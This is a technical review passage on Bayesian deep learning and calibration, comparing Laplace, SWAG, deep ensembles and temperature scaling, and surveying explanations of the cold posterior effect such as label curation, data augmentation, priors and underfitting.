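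On ordinary test images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the Laplace default had the lowest ECE of the methods compared, which included SWAG, variational inference and a cyclical sampler, and it kept the accuracy of the original network. It added almost no computation to training and prediction. SWAG took nearly twice as long as ordinary training and, with 30 samples, more than ten times as long to predict, partly because batch normalisation statistics must be recomputed for every sampled network. On unfamiliar images, the Laplace default cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 76% to 69%, but the AUROC for separating them from familiar images rose only from 92.1% to 92.2%.

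Maddox and colleagues ranked SWAG above Laplace, while Daxberger and colleagues ranked Laplace above SWAG, but they used different Laplace methods. Maddox and colleagues sampled all the weights, which invites the underfitting described above, whereas Daxberger and colleagues applied Laplace to the last layer and predicted with a formula. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), who had no stake in either method, offer a better comparison in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 30 networks for each of several tasks in image, text and molecular prediction and ranked five methods by log predictive density. On single networks, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4, last-layer Laplace 3.1 and ordinary training 4.6. SWAG therefore seems to predict better where its extra computation is acceptable.

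Users also tune the Laplace approximation after training, usually by changing the prior variance. They can choose it by held-out NLL, or by the Laplace estimate of the evidence $p(D)$, which needs no held-out data:

$$p(D)\approx p(D\mid\hat w)\,p(\hat w)\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\,(\det\Lambda)^{-1/2}.$$

*Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* calls changing the prior after training crucial in practice but not theoretically justified. The weights $\hat w$ no longer minimize the loss under the new prior. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that the Gaussian resembles the posterior, as it is for SWAG with a tuned learning rate.

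### One solution out of many

SWAG, the Laplace approximation, constant-rate SGD and most variational Gaussians describe the neighbourhood of one trained solution. If a posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks, a Gaussian that matches one of them perfectly has a KL divergence of only $\log2\approx0.69$ nats from the whole posterior, however many weights there are. Missing the second peak matters more for prediction if its networks classify some inputs differently, because predictions from the Gaussian then leave out that disagreement.

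Daxberger and colleagues argued from their experiments that describing only one peak of the posterior may be less limiting in practice than it seems. Users can also fit a SWAG or Laplace Gaussian around each of several independently trained networks, but they must then train every network.

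## Deep ensembles and early comparisons of calibration, 2017–2021

Rescaling the outputs of one trained network, or training several networks and averaging their predictions, can improve the predicted probabilities without approximating a weight posterior. Both methods are simple, so approximating the posterior is worth the extra work only if it outperforms them.

### Overconfident classifiers and temperature scaling

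In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer residual network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

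Guo and colleagues then varied the design of their networks and found that ECE grew as networks became deeper or wider. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using the statistics of each minibatch, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Stronger weight decay kept improving calibration well after accuracy had peaked, while common practice was moving towards weaker decay. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these choices cause overconfidence.

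One suggested explanation for overconfidence is that a network that already classifies almost every training image correctly can still lower its training loss by making its predictions more confident. In one run with a 110-layer network, test NLL dropped when the learning rate fell at epoch 250, then began to rise. While NLL was rising, test error fell from 29% to 27%. A user who picks the most accurate network from such a run therefore gets an overconfident one.

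Temperature scaling corrects miscalibration after training. It divides the logits by a single value $\tau$, chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. Logits of 6, 3 and 0 give a top probability of 0.95 at $\tau=1$ and 0.79 at $\tau=2$. The order of the classes does not change, so accuracy stays the same. The posterior temperature, by contrast, changes the distribution over weights.

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible corrections, such as isotonic regression, which learns a step function from old confidences to new ones. Temperature scaling was often the most effective, although it fits only a single number, $\tau$. The method assumes that the held-out data come from the same distribution as the test data, so it has no guarantee under distribution shift. It also applies the same $\tau$ to every input, so it cannot lower the network's confidence specifically where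 training data were sparse.

Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this pattern did not hold for the newest image classifiers. These models, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated as well as the most accurate. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the difference, which suggests that architecture also matters. Large networks are therefore not always overconfident, and a Bayesian method that corrects overconfidence in a 2016 residual network may have less to correct in newer architectures.

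### Training several networks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, offered an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. They trained $M$ networks on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and order of examples, and averaged their predicted probabilities. They recommended $M=5$. The networks never interact, so they can train in parallel.

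Older ensembles often trained each member on a random resample of the training set, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse, and that random initialization and shuffling of the training data gave enough variety.

For regression, each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. The variance of the ensemble's prediction is

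$$\sigma_*^2=\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2,$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. If five networks predict 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, each with variance 1, the ensemble's variance is 1.4. The extra 0.4 comes from their disagreement.

Averaging has a guarantee that does not depend on Bayes' rule. The negative logarithm is convex, so for any input

$$-\log\frac1M\sum_m p_m\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_m(-\log p_m).$$

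The ensemble's NLL is never higher than the average NLL of its members. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for forecasting El Niño, calls this perhaps their most important property. A single member could have a lower NLL than the ensemble, but in practice the ensemble usually does better than all of them.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also expected ensembles to outperform Bayesian model averaging when no single network is correct. Suppose an event has probability 0.5 and the only two available models always predict 0.3 and 0.8. After 1,000 observations, Bayes' rule puts nearly all the weight on the first model because its prediction is closer to 0.5, so the Bayesian model average is about 0.3. An equal mixture of the two models predicts 0.55 and has an expected NLL of 0.70, compared with 0.78 for the Bayesian average.

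### Whether an ensemble approximates the posterior

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as non-Bayesian. Wilson and Izmailov disagreed in 2020. With weight decay in the loss, each trained network sits at a local maximum of the posterior density, so an ensemble represents the posterior by $M$ equally weighted points:

$$q(w)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta(w-w_m).$$

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* summarises the view that a deep ensemble is a discrete approximation to the Bayesian model average. On this view, the ensemble covers several peaks of the posterior, whereas a Gaussian around one solution covers a single peak in more detail.

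The 1,000-point problem exposes a weakness in this view. The loss has one minimum, so every fully converged member ends at the same weight, and the ensemble's standard deviation is zero while the posterior's is 0.032. An ensemble's spread comes only from its members reaching different solutions. It doesn't capture the spread around each solution, which is why researchers later tried sampling around the members.

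The weights on the peaks are also wrong in general. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, considered an objective over whole distributions $Q$:

$$L(Q)=\int \ell(w)\,dQ(w)+\lambda\,D(Q,P).$$

$L$ is the negative ELBO, which the exact posterior minimises, when $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood summed over the data, $D$ is the KL divergence from $Q$ to the prior $P$ and $\lambda=1$. When $\lambda=0$, steepest descent on $L$ amounts to running gradient descent independently from random starts, which is how a deep ensemble trains. Wild and colleagues proved that the probability of a member ending in a given local minimum then equals the share of starting points that lead there.

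Suppose each member of a deep ensemble has a single weight, initialized from a standard normal distribution, and training from any initial value below 0.5 leads to the left of two minima. About 69% of the members end up on the left, even if the posterior's right-hand peak holds 90% of the probability. Training more members only brings the share closer to 69%. Wild and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

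Wild and colleagues also built ensembles that do converge to the minimiser of a regularised objective. One version adds Langevin noise to every member's updates, and another also makes the members repel each other. On eight regression datasets, plain ensembles had the lowest average NLL on three, the noisy version on three and the repelling version on two. To explain this, they ran 20 members on a loss with 2,000 minima. Members with the same starting point fell into the same minimum under all three methods and almost never left it. With so few members and so many minima, the theoretical differences between the methods are unlikely to affect predictions.

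Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, identifies a case where the ensemble does match the posterior. The network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units, exactly as many as the true function needs, and the amount of data grows without limit. The posterior then shrinks to equally weighted points, one for each reordering of the neurons, and the limiting distribution of a deep ensemble has the same form. All these reorderings compute the same function, so neither the posterior nor the ensemble has any predictive uncertainty left.

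The match no longer holds when the network has spare neurons. One neuron can then be replaced by two copies, with all its weights multiplied by $\sqrt c$ in one and $\sqrt{1-c}$ in the other. The output and the weight-decay penalty are the same for any $c$ between 0 and 1, so the posterior spreads over this continuous range instead of shrinking to points, however much data there is.

Deep ensembles also have a frequentist interpretation. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) relates them to the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data and needs no prior over weights. The dispute is over what the ensemble's spread means, and experiments can settle separately whether its predictions are good.

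### Comparing methods at their best temperature

Early comparisons of Bayesian methods often credited them with fixing overconfidence that temperature scaling would also have fixed. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argued that log-likelihoods are comparable only at each method's optimal temperature, and that the ranking can otherwise be arbitrary.

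To find that temperature without holding out training data, they split the test set in half at random, fitted $\tau$ on one half and evaluated on the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. On CIFAR-10, a single temperature-scaled network came close to test-time dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation on three of four architectures.

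Ensembles also need the correction. On ImageNet, giving each member a different random crop of the test image worsened the ensemble's raw log-likelihood but improved it after scaling. A single network averaged over 50 random crops had a scaled negative log-likelihood of 0.805, the same as an ensemble of ten networks given the standard central crop.

Ashukha and colleagues then scored every method in a common unit, the deep ensemble equivalent. A method's score is the number of independently trained networks whose averaged predictions reach the same scaled log-likelihood, with interpolation between whole numbers. For example, variational inference with 50 samples scored 1.2 on ImageNet. Its scaled negative log-likelihood was 0.920, compared with 0.938 for a single network and 0.823 for an ensemble of five.

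The reference ensembles required training 1,024 networks on CIFAR (128 for each of four architectures on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and 50 on ImageNet. The table shows how many networks an ensemble needed to match each method when the method averaged 100 samples on CIFAR or 50 on ImageNet. Dashes mark methods without an ImageNet score.

| Method | Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | Range over all CIFAR tests | ImageNet |
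|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 20.0 | 6.2–100 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 18.8 | 4.1–28.2 | – |
| Fast geometric ensemble | 9.5 | 2.9–9.5 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 6.0 | 2.0–6.0 | – |
| Variational inference | 2.4 | 1.3–2.6 | 1.2 |
| Test-time dropout | 1.5 | 1.1–1.5 | – |
| Laplace, Kronecker factors | 1.1 | 1.1–1.6 | 1.0 |

Like cyclical SGLD, a snapshot ensemble repeatedly lowers and resets the step size, but it adds no noise and saves one network at the end of each cycle. Fast geometric ensembling starts from a trained network and uses much shorter cycles, so its samples stay close together.

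The methods that move between solutions scored highest, while those that approximate the posterior around a single solution stopped improving after a few dozen samples. Injected noise does not explain this advantage, since snapshot ensembles, which add none, usually beat cyclical SGLD. Ashukha and colleagues attribute that result mostly to snapshot ensembles training longer per saved network, because cyclical SGLD saved three networks per cycle. They suspect that the snapshot ensemble scored 100 on CIFAR-10 because the members of the reference ensemble had trained too briefly.

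The scores count the networks used for prediction, not the computation used to train them, which favours deep ensembles. Cyclical SGLD needs about 1,700 epochs to produce 100 samples, as much training as six ordinary networks, yet on the wide residual network those samples performed about as well as a deep ensemble of almost 19 networks. On the CIFAR datasets, methods that save several networks from one run typically matched deep ensembles with two to five times less training, but they needed up to 25 times more computation to predict.

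The low scores for variational inference and the Laplace method are weak evidence about Bayesian inference in general. Ashukha and colleagues shrank most of the KL term in variational inference, so they were not fitting the true posterior. Their Laplace method sampled all the weights, the variant that tends to underfit. They also reused published settings instead of tuning each method for its number of samples.

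Adding members to a deep ensemble has diminishing returns. On ImageNet, going from one network to five lowered the scaled NLL from 0.935 to 0.823, and going from five to 50 lowered it only to 0.788. Gillis and Trappenberg, citing Rahaman and Thiery (2021), note that calibrating the members first also removes part of the ensemble's apparent advantage in calibration.

### Recent figures for a small classifier

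Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues provide a convenient comparison in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026). They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs and averaged the results over five random seeds. Each multi-network method used four members or passes.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | 15 min |
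| Test-time dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 18 min |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 61 min |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 75 min |

The deep ensemble cut NLL by about a third and ECE by about four fifths, but took five times as long to train. It also had the lowest NLL on heavily corrupted images. Zamyatin and colleagues compared raw probabilities, so temperature scaling might close some of the gap in ECE, though it could not close the gap in accuracy.

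BatchEnsemble is designed to give the same benefit with nearly one network's worth of weights. All members share a weight matrix $W$, and member $i$ multiplies it entry by entry by $r_is_i^{\top}$, the outer product of two learned vectors. This adds less than 1% to the number of weights, but the members were nearly identical. Their disagreement, measured by the entropy remainder, was 0.002 nats, compared with 0.037 for the deep ensemble. Training took almost as long as for the deep ensemble because each member still had to be trained on all the data. Zamyatin and colleagues caution that the method's original results, which were stronger, came from larger networks trained for longer.

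## The cold posterior effect and its explanations, 2020–2025

In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues sampled networks from the weight posterior with a more careful sampler than most earlier work had used, and the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. This was unexpected because averaging several independently trained networks improves predictions. When they sharpened the posterior, the averages became better than SGD, which they named the cold posterior effect. Researchers have since attributed the effect to the labels, data augmentation, the softmax likelihood, the prior and the approximation methods, and each explanation has some experimental support.

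### Tempering a posterior

A tempered posterior divides the negative log posterior $U$ by a number $T$, the posterior temperature:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\;\propto\;e^{-U(w)/T}=\bigl[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}.$$

At $T=1$ the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior. Below 1 it is narrower, as if every training example had appeared $1/T$ times. In the 1,000-point problem, $T=0.01$ shrinks the standard deviation from 0.032 to 0.0032, which would normally take 100,000 observations. As $T$ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates at its highest peak. Sampling from the tempered posterior only requires multiplying the variance of the sampler's injected noise by $T$.

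Variational methods that shrink the KL term temper only the likelihood. For a normal prior, this differs from tempering the whole posterior only in the prior variance, because a normal density with variance $\alpha^2$, raised to the power $1/T$ and normalized, has variance $T\alpha^2$. Tempering the whole posterior at $T=0.01$ with a prior variance of 1 is therefore the same as tempering only the likelihood at $T=0.01$ with a prior variance of 0.01. An experiment that tempers the whole posterior and lowers only $T$ also narrows the prior.

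### The 2020 experiments

Wenzel and colleagues trained a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10 with randomly flipped and shifted images and a normal prior of variance 1. The sampler ran for 1,500 epochs and saved 27 networks. At temperature $T=1$, the networks' averaged prediction had an NLL of 0.358 and an accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 92.2% for a single network trained with SGD for 200 epochs. Below $T=0.1$ the average improved sharply, and even at $T=0.0001$ it was better than both the $T=1$ average and SGD. ECE and the Brier score also improved.

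The SGD baseline used weight decay at least 100 times stronger than a prior variance of 1 implies, so it was maximizing a different posterior from the one the sampler explored.

The other test used a network with convolutional and recurrent layers (a CNN-LSTM) to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The network trained on 20,000 reviews without augmentation. Its accuracy at $T=1$ was about 82%, and the best temperatures were between roughly 0.01 and 0.2.

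### Was the sampler at fault?

A flawed sampler could produce the cold posterior effect by itself. In the 1,000-point problem, SGLD with a step size of $10^{-5}$ overestimates the posterior variance by 25%, and running it at $T=0.75$ corrects this. Wenzel and colleagues looked for four such flaws.

Wenzel et al. (2020) checked for simulation error with two diagnostics from molecular dynamics. If the simulation is accurate, the momentum follows a known normal distribution, so its average kinetic energy in each group of weights should fall inside a 99% interval 99% of the time. The average product of each weight and its gradient should also equal $T$. For the ResNet at $T=1$, 98.9% of the energies fell inside the interval with preconditioning and cyclical steps, against 67.6% with neither. The more accurate sampler predicted better, with an NLL of 0.358 against 0.507, but it remained well behind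 SGD. Because both checks are local, a chain confined to one of several isolated peaks could still pass them.

One test of whether the missing accept-or-reject step mattered compared the sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on artificial data generated from the prior, where $T=1$ is the best temperature by construction. Both samplers did best at $T=1$. The networks had only ten units per layer, and the runs used no minibatches.

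Wenzel and colleagues also varied the batch size from 32 to 256 on CIFAR-10, and the best temperature stayed below 1 at every size. The smallest batches, which have the most gradient noise, gave the best negative log-likelihood (NLL). A shortage of samples could not explain the effect either. They fitted a curve to the NLL as the number of networks grew, and estimated that infinitely many networks at $T=1$ would reach 0.341, still worse than the cold posteriors.

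There is stronger evidence that the effect can occur without a faulty sampler. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) found it in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, when the model assumed more noise than the data contained. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, cite this result as a reason to look for causes other than inaccurate inference, though they concede that their own sampler could be inaccurate even when its diagnostics look right.

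### Wenzel and colleagues on the prior and the likelihood

The normal prior was a suspected cause of the cold posterior effect. When Wenzel and colleagues drew weights from it without training, a typical network put most of its probability on the same few classes for every image. But the effect persisted across prior variances from 0.001 to 10. In plain fully connected networks, adding layers or units lowered the temperature that gave the best predictions, which suggested that the prior did more harm in larger models.

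They also tested whether SGD benefits from a good initialisation that a long sampling run destroys. They trained with SGD, sampled for 500 epochs and switched back to SGD, which recovered its original performance.

The likelihood seemed an unlikely culprit, because SGD uses the same one successfully. Still, several common techniques do not fit the textbook definition of a likelihood. Batch normalisation, for instance, makes the prediction for one image depend on the other images in its minibatch. Wenzel and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet without augmentation and with a normalisation method that treats each image separately:

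| Clean-likelihood ResNet-20 | $T=1$ | $T=0.019$ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.1% ± 0.13 | 87.8% ± 0.16 |
| NLL | 0.392 ± 0.002 | 0.393 ± 0.015 |

They called the result "slightly inconclusive" and judged that the likelihood probably did not cause the effect, since the IMDB network already had a clean likelihood. The results seem to count against that judgement more than the paper acknowledged. After the change to a clean likelihood, the cold posterior's accuracy advantage over the $T=1$ posterior fell from more than four points to 0.7, and its advantage in NLL vanished. The $T=1$ posterior lost about one point of accuracy.

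### Curated labels

Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, attributed the effect mainly to how benchmark datasets are assembled. CIFAR-10's labellers were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly excluding one, and ImageNet's creators required several workers to agree on each image.

Suppose $S$ people label an image independently, each choosing class $y$ with probability $p(y\mid x,w)$, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. Then

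$$P(\text{image enters with label }y\mid x,w)=\prod_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w)=p(y\mid x,w)^S .$$

One recorded label stands for $S$ matching ones. The log-likelihood is $S$ times larger, just as if someone had tempered the likelihood with $T=1/S$. With two classes and five labellers, the filter works like this:

| Chance that one labeller says A | All five say A | All five say B | Image discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
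| 0.99 | 0.951 | about $10^{-10}$ | 0.049 |
| 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.00001 | 0.410 |
| 0.7 | 0.168 | 0.002 | 0.830 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.938 |

The correct likelihood is proportional to $p^S$ because the labellers' agreement is itself evidence about the weights. Five people rarely agree on an ambiguous image, so a network that assigns probability 0.5 to the label of an image in the dataset is probably wrong about it, whichever label the image has. The probability of the label given that the labellers agreed, which is 0.99998 for the 0.9 image, leaves out this evidence.

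The match with a cold posterior is only approximate. Each discarded image is evidence that the network should be unsure about it, and contributes a factor of $1-\sum_y p(y\mid x,w)^S$ to the likelihood. Benchmarks don't include those images, and averaging over them instead would require the distribution of all candidate images, which nobody has. Cold posteriors omit this factor. They also predict a single labeller's label, even though the test images have usually passed through the same filter as the training images.

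Aitchison simulated curation with a Gaussian process and 50 data points. $T=1$ was best under the full likelihood, which includes the discarded points. With the usual shortcuts in both training and testing, the best temperature fell roughly like $1/S$, but it stayed near 1 when only training used the shortcut. Noci and colleagues found the same pattern with real images, using a trained network as the labeller. Curating the training set alone produced no cold posterior effect, but curating the test set as well did. At least part of the curation effect therefore comes from testing on easy images, where extra confidence improves the score.

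Aitchison also tested the theory on photographs of galaxies, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One dataset contained the images the volunteers agreed on most and the other a random selection, with 2,500 training images in each. As the temperature fell, test NLL and error shrank by a factor of about three on the curated images and by about 20% on the random ones. This is the best direct evidence for the theory because the two datasets differed only in curation, though some of the effect remained without curation.

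The other experiments are harder to interpret. The cold posterior effect was strong when each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images had a single label, and it nearly disappeared when each had about 50 human labels. But 50 labels make the log-likelihood about 50 times larger, much as a temperature of 1/50 would, so this result was close to guaranteed. Aitchison accepts this and replies that Bayes' rule requires conditioning on all the labels. Adding random errors to CIFAR-10's labels weakened the effect and eventually reversed it.

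The main evidence against curation as the usual cause of the cold posterior effect comes from Noci and colleagues. They found that $T=1$ was close to optimal on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, when they trained without augmentation, even though both datasets are curated.

### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, and the cold posterior effect disappeared. Noci and colleagues confirmed this and found that restoring augmentation brought the effect back on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

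Kapoor and colleagues explained the mechanism in 2022, according to Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*. Ordinary augmentation undercounts the data. Wenzel and colleagues' recipe shifts each image by up to four pixels in each direction and may flip it, which gives $9\times9\times2=162$ versions. Each time the image comes up, the sampler sees one version at random, so over a long run it targets

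$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{162}\sum_{k=1}^{162}\log p(y_i\mid x_{ik},w).$$

Each augmented version of an example counts as 1/162 of an observation. If all 162 were independent observations, the correct posterior would have $T=1/162\approx0.006$ and a suitably adjusted prior. Noci and colleagues point out that they are not independent, so the right temperature lies between 1/162 and 1. Heek and Kalchbrenner (2020) had already guessed at a value by counting every example five times to allow for augmentation, which amounts to $T=1/5$.

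Wenzel and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same sum. In their analysis, the true model averages the probabilities over versions of an image and then takes the logarithm, and the sum above is a lower bound on the result. On this view, each image still has only one label and the dataset size needs no adjustment.

In 2022, Nabarro and colleagues tested whether the cold posterior effect arises because data augmentation makes the likelihood improper. They built a proper likelihood for augmented data and the effect remained, so the improper likelihood cannot be the whole explanation. The effect also appeared in the IMDB network, which was trained without augmentation, so augmentation is not necessary for it.

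### A likelihood with no noise setting

In regression, a user who knows that the measurements are precise can set a small noise variance in the likelihood. In the 1,000-point problem, lowering the variance from 1 to 0.01 narrows the posterior by the same amount as setting $T=0.01$, and Bayes' rule still holds. Marek and colleagues, following Kapoor and colleagues, point out that a softmax classifier has no noise variance to set, so the user cannot specify in its likelihood that almost all the labels are correct.

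Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.99 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images adds about 4,800 nats to the log-likelihood, or about 0.018 nats for each of the roughly 270,000 weights in ResNet-20. The gain cancels out if the range available to each weight is about 2% narrower in the more confident networks. This rough calculation suggests that a posterior at $T=1$ can easily favour networks that fit the training labels loosely.

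A prior that favours confident predictions could supply the missing information. Making the weights larger is not enough. Marek and colleagues varied the width of the normal prior on augmented CIFAR-10, and every posterior at $T=1$ had low confidence, even when untrained networks drawn from the prior were highly confident. The prior has to act on the predictions. Kapoor and colleagues tried a Dirichlet prior, whose log density is

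$$(\alpha-1)\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \hat y_k ,$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. For $\alpha<1$ it rewards very small probabilities, and so indirectly rewards confidence. Unfortunately the density grows without limit as any $\hat y_k$ approaches zero, and the resulting posterior over weights is not a valid distribution. Kapoor and colleagues used a Gaussian approximation that matched a cold posterior. Marek and colleagues showed that this approximation had quietly changed the likelihood as well as the prior, and that neither change worked as well alone.

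Marek and colleagues' own fix, DirClip, gives no further reward for lowering a log probability past a floor such as −50. With augmentation on and no tempering, lowering $\alpha$ raised ResNet-20's test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly as high as a cold posterior. But below $\alpha=0.8$, sampling chains that started from random weights collapsed to 10% accuracy, because when a network starts out confident in a wrong answer, the gradient can make it more confident. Marek and colleagues had to start from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

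DirClip's test NLL also worsened as its accuracy rose. Most experiments averaged only eight networks, and sometimes all eight assigned the true class a tiny probability. DirClip needed about 200 samples to match the likelihood that a cold posterior reached with about 20, which makes it much less appealing for anyone who wants calibrated probabilities.

Marek and colleagues also proposed a prior proportional to $(\max_k\hat y_k)^{1/T-1}$. When the network's top class is correct, the product of this prior and the ordinary likelihood is $\hat y^{1/T}$, which is the cold likelihood. At $T=0.1$, if the network gives the correct class probability 0.9, the product and the cold likelihood are both 0.35. If it gives a wrong class 0.9 and the true class 0.1, the cold likelihood is $10^{-10}$ but the product is 0.04. Because the product penalizes confident mistakes so much less, the posterior has too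 many local peaks for anyone to sample it in practice. The construction still shows that a cold posterior approximates a legitimate one wherever the network fits its training labels.

### Priors over weights

Other work kept the prior on the weights but changed its shape. Fortuin and colleagues (2021) examined the weights that SGD finds and tried priors that resembled their distribution. According to Noci and colleagues, heavy-tailed priors improved the performance of fully connected networks and reduced the cold posterior effect. In convolutional networks, heavy-tailed priors removed the effect but improved performance less, while correlated priors improved performance but did not remove the effect.

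Noci and colleagues tested the prior's influence by shrinking the dataset. The log-likelihood grows with the number of examples and the log prior does not, so a bad prior should do the most damage on small datasets. They trained on random subsets of SVHN without augmentation, keeping the number of gradient steps fixed. The cold posterior effect was absent on the full dataset but appeared on subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images, and it was stronger on the smaller ones. Curation cannot explain this, since a random subset is as curated as the full dataset. A toy problem with two clusters of points and a straight-line boundary showed the same pattern, and there the cold posterior gave simpler boundaries than the Bayes posterior.

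This also makes Aitchison's experiments harder to interpret, since they used 2,500 and 10,000 training images. A small dataset could explain the cold posterior effect that remained on the uncurated galaxy images, but not the difference between the curated and uncurated images.

### Underfitting as the common factor

Zhang (2024; not the author of the cyclical sampler) gives the most general account in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*. Lowering the temperature always lowers the average training NLL of the sampled networks, at a rate proportional to the variance of their log-likelihoods. If the test NLL falls too, some other distribution over weights fits both the training and the test data better than the Bayes posterior does. The cold posterior effect therefore occurs only when the Bayes posterior underfits in this sense.

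The result nearly restates the effect and does not identify what causes the underfitting. It does show that not every misspecified model produces a cold posterior effect. In Zhang's linear regression with an exact posterior, one misspecified likelihood caused underfitting and another caused overfitting, and in the overfitting case a temperature above 1 gave better predictions.

Zhang also defends cold posteriors against the charge that they break Bayes' rule. The usual objection is that $p^{1/T}$ is not a probability, because its values no longer sum to one across the classes. But one can divide by the sum and multiply by it again:

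$$p(y\mid x,w)^{1/T}=\frac{p(y\mid x,w)^{1/T}}{\sum_k p(k\mid x,w)^{1/T}}\;\times\;\sum_k p(k\mid x,w)^{1/T}.$$

The tempered likelihood $p(y\mid x,w)^{1/T}$ equals the fraction $p(y\mid x,w)^{1/T}/\sum_c p(c\mid x,w)^{1/T}$ multiplied by the sum in its denominator. The fraction is a valid likelihood. The sum does not involve the observed label, so it can become part of a prior that depends on the training inputs. With two classes and $T=1/2$, a network that gives the observed label probability 0.9 has a likelihood of $0.81/0.82=0.988$ and a prior factor of 0.82, while a network that predicts 0.5 has a prior factor of 0.5. The new prior therefore favours networks that are confident on the training images, whether or not their predictions are correct. When $1/T=S$, the sum is also the probability that $S$ labellers agree in Aitchison's model.

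This defence is incomplete because a Bayesian who adopted the new likelihood would also predict with it and report a probability of 0.988, whereas cold posterior experiments average the original probability of 0.9.

Most of the explanations are compatible on this account. Curated labels, undercounted augmentation and a softmax with no parameter for label noise all result in a model that assumes its labels are noisier than they are, and a poor prior can prevent a close fit even when the likelihood is right. Noci and colleagues reproduced the effect separately with synthetic curation, augmentation and small subsets, and concluded that it probably has no single cause and no simple fix. The account fits the results on network size less well, because Zhang expects larger networks to underfit less and show a weaker effect, while Wenzel and colleagues saw the effect grow with depth and width. This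 may be because Wenzel and colleagues used a prior variance of 1 for every width.

### Conflicting results on film reviews

The cold posterior effect is hardest to explain in the IMDB network, because the network is trained without data augmentation and the published results disagree. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella et al., 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) compared several methods on this 2.7-million-weight network across a range of temperatures, using five random seeds for each result.

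The Gaussian approximations, Laplace and variational inference with independent weights, showed a strong cold posterior effect, performing much better below $T=1$. The two versions of SGHMC, one with a single long chain and the other with several parallel chains, showed a very mild effect. With parallel chains, lower temperatures made predictions worse, and $T=0$ gives an ordinary deep ensemble. Duffield and colleagues conclude that the effect comes more from crude approximations than from Bayesian learning itself. Izmailov and colleagues' full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs, which also used no data augmentation, support this conclusion.

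Cooling would help a Gaussian approximation even if the true posterior needed no cooling. In the earlier example of a network with output $w_1w_2$, a Laplace draw one standard deviation out in the loose direction gave an output of 0.5 where the data implied 1. At $T=0.01$ the corresponding draw gives 0.995, because it stays close to the trained weights, where the approximation holds.

But Wenzel and colleagues found a strong effect on the same task using a stochastic gradient sampler with good diagnostics instead of a Gaussian approximation. One difference is that they used a prior variance of 1, while Duffield and colleagues used 1/40, the value Izmailov and colleagues had chosen. The narrower prior may have removed most of the problem, in which case the cause would be a bad prior instead of bad inference. Wenzel and colleagues' finding that no prior variance removes the effect does not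 contradict this, because it came from the ResNet on augmented images, where undercounted data would produce the effect under any of the priors they tried.

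## Comparing cheap methods with full-batch sampling, 2021–2025

Researchers debating cold posteriors repeatedly questioned whether the samplers were accurate, which was hard to settle without trustworthy posterior samples for comparison. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues produced such samples by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on modern networks, computing every gradient on all the training data. This took thousands of times more computation than the methods they wanted to check, so they did not propose it as a practical method.

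### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws a sample

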